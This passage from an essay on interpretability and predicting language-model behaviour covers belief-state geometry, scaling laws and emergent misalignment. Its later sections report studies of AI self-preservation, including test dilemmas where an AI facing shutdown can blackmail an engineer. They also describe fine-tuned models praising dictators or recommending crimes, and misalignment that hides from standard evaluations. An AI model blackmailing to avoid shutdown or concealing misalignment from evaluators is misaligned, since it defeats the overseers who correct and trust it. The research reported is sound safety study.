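Nanda and Gross started with trained networks and looked for their algorithms, whereas Shai and colleagues (2024) predicted what they would find. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* describes how they trained transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences from random processes with known hidden states. An ideal observer who sees only the symbols would track a *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far.

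Suppose the hidden state is A, B or C. At each tick it stays the same with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The process then prints a letter, which matches the state with probability 0.85 and is each of the other letters with probability 0.075. An observer with no earlier information should update as follows:

| Letters seen | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
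|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

Each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about A, B or C. In Shai and colleagues' main example, a process of this type, the points for all possible histories form a fractal. They predicted that a linear map could recover this fractal from the network's internal activity.

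They fitted such a map by regression and found the fractal. In another process, some belief states differ even though they give the same probabilities for the next symbol. Several layers of the network, taken together, also distinguished these states. The network therefore held information about the more distant future, although it was trained only to predict the next symbol.

In *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) studied how transformers compute belief states. The ideal observer updates its beliefs after each symbol, but attention processes all earlier symbols in parallel. They worked out how this limits the first layer and correctly predicted the distorted shapes it produces. Later layers refine these shapes.

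The hidden process fixed the target in advance and the map was linear, so the researchers had far less freedom than the flexible maps that matched algorithms to random networks would have given them. However, a regression shows only that the information is present. Showing that the network relies on it requires changing the represented belief and checking that the predictions change accordingly.

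The belief states follow from the process and probability theory, without reference to any network. In this respect they resemble Abbott's theorems about Turing machines, which apply to anything that implements one. Whether a particular transformer tracks belief states, however, depends on its weights.

### Does every network have an algorithm?

A network's full list of matrices is a step-by-step procedure, so in one sense every network has an algorithm. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, finds this unsatisfying because people expect an algorithm to be something they can understand and pass on. He defines an algorithm as a finite graph whose arrows are labeled with the names of operations. A program implements the algorithm if one can build it by replacing each arrow with code for the named operation.

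One program can implement many algorithms in this sense. For example, a program that finds remainders by repeated subtraction implements both a version of Euclid's algorithm that specifies repeated subtraction and a version that specifies only taking the remainder. A network could likewise implement both the pizza algorithm and the more general one that McCracken and colleagues describe.

Seiller proposes a condition to pick out the informative cases: a program has a *succinct* algorithm if it implements one of size at most *f*(*n*), where *n* is the program's size and *f*(*n*)/*n* tends to zero as *n* grows. He argues that a network has an algorithm in the interesting sense only if it meets this condition, though he leaves the definition of an algorithm unchanged. He concludes, by a counting argument like the one for random strings, that the share of programs that meet the condition tends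 to zero as programs get larger.

The condition needs tightening, because a graph with a single arrow labelled "add modulo 113" is very short, and the whole network can serve as the code for that arrow. The counting argument works only if a fixed procedure turns the labels into code, since otherwise the code can hide the complexity. The definition also requires an exact match. Nanda's five cosines leave 5% of the variance unexplained, so even this well-understood network would probably fail, and Seiller lists approximate implementation as future work. The counting result is also about typical programs, but training selects very untypical ones.

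A short description of the weights is not enough to show that a network has learned to add. The training program, its random seed and the list of training pairs are a short description of Nanda's network, because they reproduce it exactly. The same program with an earlier stopping point is an equally short description of a network that has memorised its training pairs and can't add.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also hold that an explanation has to do more than compress. They argue that the internal structure of a network that generalises is an implicit explanation of its behaviour, and that researchers can extract it. An explanation that gives the same outputs as the network is *explanatorily faithful* only if its intermediate steps also match the network's activity layer by layer.

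The clock and pizza algorithms show why this distinction is useful, since their outputs alone don't distinguish them. But whether the steps match depends on which alignment maps are allowed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation. That is hard to reconcile with the addition networks, where a general account and a detailed one can both be true answers to different questions.

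The *principle of explanatory optimism* is the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. Its proponents say the field has to assume this, because otherwise the search for such explanations would be hopeless. Networks that add two numbers or find the largest of four are weak evidence for it, because those tasks have short solutions that people already knew.

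## Regularities in the behaviour of whole language models

Researchers have worked out the algorithms of networks that add two numbers, but not of an entire large language model. People still predict how large language models behave, using regularities stated without reference to weights or circuits. *Scaling laws* relate a model's error to the amount of computing used to train it. Descriptions of character, such as "honest" or "malicious", are meant to predict how a model will act in situations nobody has tried.

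### The loss curve

A language model gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the average of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model with a loss of 3 bits is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A code based on the model would need 3 bits per token, so a model with a lower loss compresses text better.

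*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the usual form of the curve for a family of models:

$$L(C)=L_\infty+A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

Here *C* is the compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, and $L_\infty$ is a floor that remains however large *C* gets, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Developers estimate the floor, *A* and α from small pilot runs. Suppose the floor is 2 bits, α is 0.1, and *A* is 1 when compute is measured in multiples of the smallest run:

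| Compute | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in bits | 3.00 | 2.79 | 2.63 | 2.50 | 2.25 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of whatever loss remains above the floor.

Leaving out the floor distorts the forecast. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that this can easily make the exponent less than half its proper value. In the example, a curve drawn through the first two points without a floor has an exponent of about 0.03. It predicts a loss of 1.96 bits at a million times the compute, which is impossible because it is below the floor.

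Small errors also grow as a fit is extrapolated further. If α might be 0.01 higher or lower, the part of the loss above the floor is uncertain by about 7% at a thousand times the compute and 15% at a million times. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) calculates how an error in one pilot run affects a forecast made by fitting a straight line to the logarithms. If there are four pilots, each ten times the size of the last, and the forecast is for a run a hundred times larger than the biggest, a 1% error in the biggest pilot's loss shifts the forecast by 1.3%. The same error in the second smallest shifts it by 0.1% in the opposite direction.

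### How well the curve predicts larger models

*Predict before you train* (2026) reports an unusually clean test on transformers trained with particle-physics data rather than language. The researchers fitted the curve using only compute budgets of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, then trained five larger models, the largest with 113 times as much compute as any in the fit. The forecasts were wrong by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at worst.

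Expressing a forecast's error as a percentage of the total loss can make the forecast look better than it is, because the total includes the floor. In the example above, going from 1,000 to 100,000 units of compute lowers the loss from 2.50 to 2.32 bits. A forecast of no improvement would be wrong by only 8%. An error of 0.26% would be small even compared with that.

The experimenters set the compute themselves, so the curve held under intervention on compute, but it is less robust to other interventions. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* notes that changing the training data or the optimisation method can change the curve, and recommends looking for a trend in the errors before relying on a fit. The constants are therefore specific to a training recipe, even if the same formula fits many recipes.

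The law is weaker for a model's abilities, which are what people usually care about. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts accuracy on benchmark tasks directly from compute. For models with up to 6.7 times the compute of any in the fit, the average error was below three percentage points. But the fit left out runs that scored less than five points above random guessing, because their results were too noisy. The result is therefore good evidence that one can extrapolate an ability that has already appeared, but hardly any evidence about when a new one will appear.

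Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, report that as the loss falls smoothly, accuracy on individual tasks may rise, level off or get worse. One reason is that averaging the loss over all tokens can hide a large change on the few that matter for a task. If a thousand-token text contains one digit that is the answer to a sum, raising the model's loss on that digit from 0.1 to 5 bits adds only about 0.005 bits to the average. They trained a small network to forecast accuracy from the losses on individual tokens and the accuracies so far. Across 66 tasks its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve based on the average loss.

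In the terms of the earlier section on prediction, task accuracy isn't closed at the level of average loss, since finer information improves the forecast. (Some of the improvement may come from the record of past accuracies, which is not a lower-level fact.)

### Why the details might drop out

It is surprising that three constants can summarise the training of models with billions of weights. This is partly because the loss is a mean over a huge number of predictions, so the oddities of individual predictions mostly cancel, as they do in Strevens's coin tosses. This averaging explains why the curve is smooth, but not why it follows a power law.

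There is a simple way to get a power law. Imagine that text depends on a vast stock of facts, and that the *k*th most common fact comes up with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^1.1. If a model learns the *n* most common facts, and *n* is proportional to compute, the share of text that depends on facts it hasn't learned is roughly proportional to

$$\sum_{k>n}\frac1{k^{1.1}}\approx 10\,n^{-0.1}.$$

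This falls in the same way as the excess loss in the example. But the argument derives a power law in the loss by assuming one in the data, so it mostly replaces the question of why the loss follows a power law with the question of why the data do.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports experiments with transformers that predict random walks on graphs, in which a walker moves from point to point along randomly chosen links. Power laws fitted the resulting losses nearly as well as they fit those for natural language, and sometimes better. A random walk has no grammar or subject matter, so a power law does not require either. This is an important clue to why a scaling law can leave out such details, but it is not yet a derivation of the law, and developers still have to measure the exponent in pilot runs.

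### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

A trait description is supposed to predict a model's choices, rather than a number as a scaling law does. To work as a law, the description should hold in contexts unlike the ones that suggested it, and after changes to the model or its instructions. Knowing the training data or the model's internal activity should also give no reason to correct it.

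The best-known evidence that models have something like a character is *emergent misalignment*, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises their experiment. They fine-tuned a language model (trained it a little further) on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. When they asked it questions unrelated to code, it sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The 6% figure better indicates how broad the effect is, because nobody picked those 48 questions for their results.

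As a control, Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same kind of insecure code, but with users requesting it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) adds that training on secure code doesn't produce it either. The effect therefore depends on both the insecure code and the request that comes with it. One natural interpretation is that secretly giving a user dangerous code is evidence of malice, while supplying a teacher with examples isn't.

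Other researchers have since found the effect in many settings. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists training data that produce it, from bad medical advice to *reward hacks*, which are ways of getting a high score without doing the task. Harmless data can also have surprising effects. For example, training on outdated bird names can change the identity a model presents in unrelated conversations.

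There are two main explanations of why training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour so broadly. On the inference account, bad data serves as evidence about what sort of author would write it, and training changes the model's representation of the author to match. The model already uses this representation in every kind of text, so the change affects its behaviour in all of them. On the rival account, training changes whatever directions of internal activity help with the narrow task, and some of these happen to affect other behaviour too.

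*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested these accounts on an open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. It reports that a small set of persona-related directions, present before the fine-tuning, carries the broad misalignment. This fits the inference account well, but the by-product account also relies on existing directions, so their existence alone doesn't decide between the two. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the question as open because supporters of each explanation have used different models and data.

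### Changing the trait directly

If "malicious" refers to a real variable in the model, changing that variable should change the model's behaviour. According to *Follow the Gradient*, Wang and colleagues found "misaligned persona" features in models. The activity of these features predicts emergent misalignment, and changing it makes the misalignment stronger or weaker.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a similar experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, another open model. Fine-tuning on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. The researchers then steered the fine-tuned model towards honesty in two ways, both using a direction of activity that represented honesty in the original model.

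| | Score on a test of honesty | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning | 46.2% | 40.7% |
| Steered, first method | 79.4% | 24.2% |
| Steered, second method | 74.6% | 20.8% |

An honesty direction from the original model still worked after fine-tuning, so the description "honest" remained usable despite a substantial change to the weights. But steering with it made the model more honest than it had ever been and still left at least a fifth of its answers misaligned, so a lack of honesty explains at most part of the misalignment.

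Misalignment may not be a single trait. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to make harmful recommendations. Two models could therefore give misaligned answers equally often and still need different precautions. For this reason, the paper's benchmark measures eight behaviours separately. It also compares each harmful training set with a matched harmless one.

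A trait can also seem to disappear when it has only become harder to find. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. After the second round, the models gave far fewer misaligned answers to the usual test questions. But even after as many as 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o still sometimes gave misaligned answers when its system prompt was about coding. Such answers were rare, but a developer who used only the usual questions would have concluded that the model was fine.

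This is like the altered chain, where states A1 and A2 look the same in the record but lead to different futures. The retrained model and an ordinary one can give the same answers to the usual questions. The label "aligned" omits the fact that one of them was once trained on insecure code, which lets someone who knows it predict where the two models will differ.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* also reports Minder and colleagues' objection that training only on narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training. They recommend mixing in benign data.

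### Good behaviour that stays narrow

Developers would like training in good behaviour to carry over to new situations as easily as training in bad behaviour seems to. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has found that it often doesn't. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on several sets of data. They measured how often it took the unethical option in three fictional dilemmas where an AI can reach its goal by doing something unethical. In one of them, an AI that is about to be shut down discovers that the engineer responsible is having an affair, and can blackmail him.

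| Further training | Unethical actions, roughly |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) of an AI not taking the unethical option in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar transcripts in which the AI also reasons about its values | 3% |
| A larger set of those (85 million tokens) | 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

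Every transcript in the second row shows the right action in a situation much like the test, but the rate fell by only a third. The advice data worked far better, even though the dilemmas in them are faced by a person and the AI only explains what to do and why.

The advice also improved results on a broader audit of the model's behaviour more than training on the dilemmas did. Training on the dilemmas can nearly eliminate misbehaviour on the test without improving results on separate audits, so the test becomes a worse guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on them.

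Other results suggest that "Claude is ethical" is a description with many hidden conditions, including some that would not affect an ethical person's conduct, such as the presence of unused tools. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse in one dilemma when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Anthropic's earlier safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chat, did not carry over well to tasks in which a model uses software tools. Listing some tools in the training exercises and varying the instructions helped the model improve faster on the dilemmas, even though no exercise required the tools.

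Kutasov and colleagues suggest that where safety training has gaps, the model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. They tested this by training models on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In separate experiments, the advantage of such training persisted through *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which a program rewards good responses.

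*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning can end up with different values if they were first trained on different documents about how they should behave. A set of refusals, for instance, is consistent with either respect for the law or concern for the victim. A model's fine-tuning examples are therefore not enough to predict how it will act in a new case.

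Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

These findings don't contradict emergent misalignment, because an effect can reach many topics and still show up in only 6% of answers. The inference account may also explain why some training spreads and some doesn't. A transcript in which an AI ignores a chance to cheat fits many characters, including one that didn't notice the chance, whereas a careful explanation of why cheating would be wrong fits fewer. This interpretation is plausible, but it was made after the fact. Until researchers can use it to predict how far the effects of training on a new dataset will spread, "this model has a good character" is best taken as a summary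 of the model's behaviour in the contexts people have tested, with some predictive value for similar ones.

### Where to look for explanations

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the writer Laura Hiscott argue that researchers should start from higher-level properties. They point out that meteorologists don't track every molecule and psychologists don't add up the contributions of single neurons. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can keep in mind perhaps a paragraph, or about a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, nobody would need such a large model. They conclude that any explanation short enough to understand must leave out the rare cases, where the dangers often are.

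They also cite disappointing results from earlier attempts to explain neural networks. *Saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a decision, barely changed when researchers replaced some of a network's layers with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern did not hold on another dataset. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, researchers spent months identifying some of the parts involved in one task, but these parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

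The argument about size is sound for a complete explanation of a model, but much weaker against an explanation of one behaviour, which can be short even if the model is large. Losing rare cases is at least as much of a problem for higher-level descriptions. For example, the label "aligned" did not cover the misalignment that returned with coding instructions.

Mechanistic researchers reply that models with the same behaviour can work in different ways, as the clock and pizza networks do. This is a practical concern for large models, since Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If models do more of their reasoning internally, what they write will be less useful for working out why they acted as they did.

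This reply works against anyone who would study only outputs, but Hendrycks and Hiscott favour *representation engineering*, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that stand for things like honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. The Llama experiment above is an example. Hendrycks and Hiscott disagree with mechanistic researchers about what size of internal part is worth naming, and about whether explanations should be built up from neurons and circuits.

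Some mechanistic researchers have moved towards higher-level descriptions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind say they are shifting from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises tests. A simple difference between patterns of activity was useful there without a full account of the circuits. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, including new research at "different levels of abstraction".

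Other researchers want to keep working from the bottom up. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* sets out the hope that rigorous work on small models will reveal motifs that recur in large ones. That would partly answer the objection about size, because researchers would need to explain each motif only once. Cammarata is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model become easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data. Almost none of the neurons in that layer made sense in the original model. The same model had supplied a favourite example for the long-held view that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neurons, a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

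Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, a dictionary of every neuron would be enormous, and a reader would need a higher-level account to know which entries matter for a given behaviour.

### Looking for a thermodynamics of language models

*Interpretability through two lenses*, an essay by a researcher with a background in physics, recommends looking for a few variables that might describe language models, as pressure and temperature describe a gas. It cites signs that different networks converge on similar patterns. Some networks follow much the same path through training, and researchers can translate between the internal representations of some models with a linear map.

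A commenter on the essay objects that such variables would be too coarse for safety, because if a one-sentence rhyme can get a model to ignore its training, a quantity averaged over millions of weights will not reflect that effect. The commenter adds that a variable is valuable only if people can use it to steer the model predictably and with little effort. The author replies that the thermodynamic law was only an illustration and that the details of features and circuits are useful too.

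The commenter's point applies to the loss curve, the physics-like regularity that people already have. Temperature predicts pressure well because pressure is an average over many collisions, and the loss curve also predicts an average. But a jailbreak is a single event that may depend on the exact words of one prompt, so there is no reason to expect its details to cancel out.

### Sorting explanations by level

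Some of these disputes are easier to follow once we know what each explanation is about. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed the usual way to sort explanations in his 1982 book *Vision*. His *computational* level describes what a system computes and why, the *algorithmic* level describes its representations and the steps it takes, and the *implementation* level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. For the network that adds modulo 113, the three levels describe, in order, addition, the combination of circles, and the chips that multiply the matrices.

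Levels of explanation are harder to apply to a language model. We could describe it as computing the probabilities of the next token, following instructions, or doing whatever the current user asked for, and we would look for different mistakes under each description. It is also unclear whether the weights belong to the algorithm or to its implementation. The loss curve fits badly at any level, because it describes how a family of models changes with training and not the steps that any one model takes.

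*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* (2026) instead sorts explanations along four axes: level of organisation, mode of analysis, time span and breadth of generalisation. It applies them to work on grokking and on *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. These axes separate explanations that Marr's scheme groups together. An account of the circles in one trained addition network covers a single model at one time, whereas a scaling law covers many models over a range of training budgets. The two don't compete because they address different questions. A taxonomy can't determine which explanations are true or which regularities count as laws.

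### Are grammar and belief real patterns in these models?

Linguists' higher-level theory of language is a good test case because it long predates language models. The linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald argue that grammatical structures are real patterns in Dennett's sense, both in people and in language models. They respond to 25 commentaries on that argument in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026).

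Several critics of language models think that a system trained on strings of words can learn only which strings are common. Question formation can test this claim. English speakers turn "The child can sleep" into a question by moving "can" to the front. This example fits both the rule "move the first auxiliary verb" and the rule "move the auxiliary of the main clause". The rules differ on "The child who has eaten can sleep", where the first gives "Has the child who eaten can sleep?" and the second gives "Can the child who has eaten sleep?" In 2018 McCoy and colleagues found that recurrent networks, an older design, learned the first rule. But in 2025 Ahuja and colleagues trained models on the same data with a different, more realistic objective, and the models learned the second rule.

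Futrell and Mahowald also cite interventions inside models. Changing one part of a network's activity can affect several related constructions in the same way, which suggests that the model represents what the constructions have in common. They admit that the models' internal parses can be wrong and don't always generalise as people's do. Grammar is therefore a fairly good higher-level description of these models. It makes predictions about new sentences and interventions support it, but it needs corrections.

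Nefdt and Ladyman question whether the patterns are in the language or in the head. They also suggest that the comparison with Dennett may be backwards, since the Game of Life has a simple lower level with complex patterns above it, whereas Futrell and Mahowald treat grammar as a tidy theory of something messy underneath. Futrell and Mahowald answer that beliefs are a better comparison than the gliders in Life. You believed that the moon isn't made of cheese before you ever thought about it, so probably nothing in your head corresponds to that particular belief, yet it helps to predict what you will say. This is a fair answer, because Dennett's criterion doesn't require the lower level to be simple.

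The philosopher Raphaël Millière accepts the idea of real patterns but thinks that Futrell and Mahowald expect too little from mechanistic work. He thinks it could establish which algorithm a model uses for a linguistic task. Futrell and Mahowald agree that this would be valuable but doubt that the answers will be so clear-cut. Sutter and colleagues showed that researchers can find structure that isn't there if they use a flexible enough alignment map, and the computations in both brains and large networks are often approximate.

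Philip Resnik, and Nair and Phillips in a separate commentary, use Marr's levels to make a narrower objection. They argue that a model doesn't necessarily use the same steps as a person just because it produces the same sentences. Resnik imagines aliens who learn to write by reading every text on Earth, and asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours. He also notes that sharks and dolphins both find prey in murky water, but sharks sense electric fields while dolphins use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald reply that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal from sharks they could examine freely. That is true, but part of what they would learn is that two different mechanisms can produce the same ability, as Resnik argues.

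Belief is a harder case than grammar in these models, because it isn't always clear whose beliefs a description is about. After training Claude models on documents about Anthropic's principles, Kutasov and colleagues asked them open-ended questions in two ways, "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The answers differed, and a gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Anyone predicting the model's behaviour from its beliefs has to know which of the two questions a new situation resembles.
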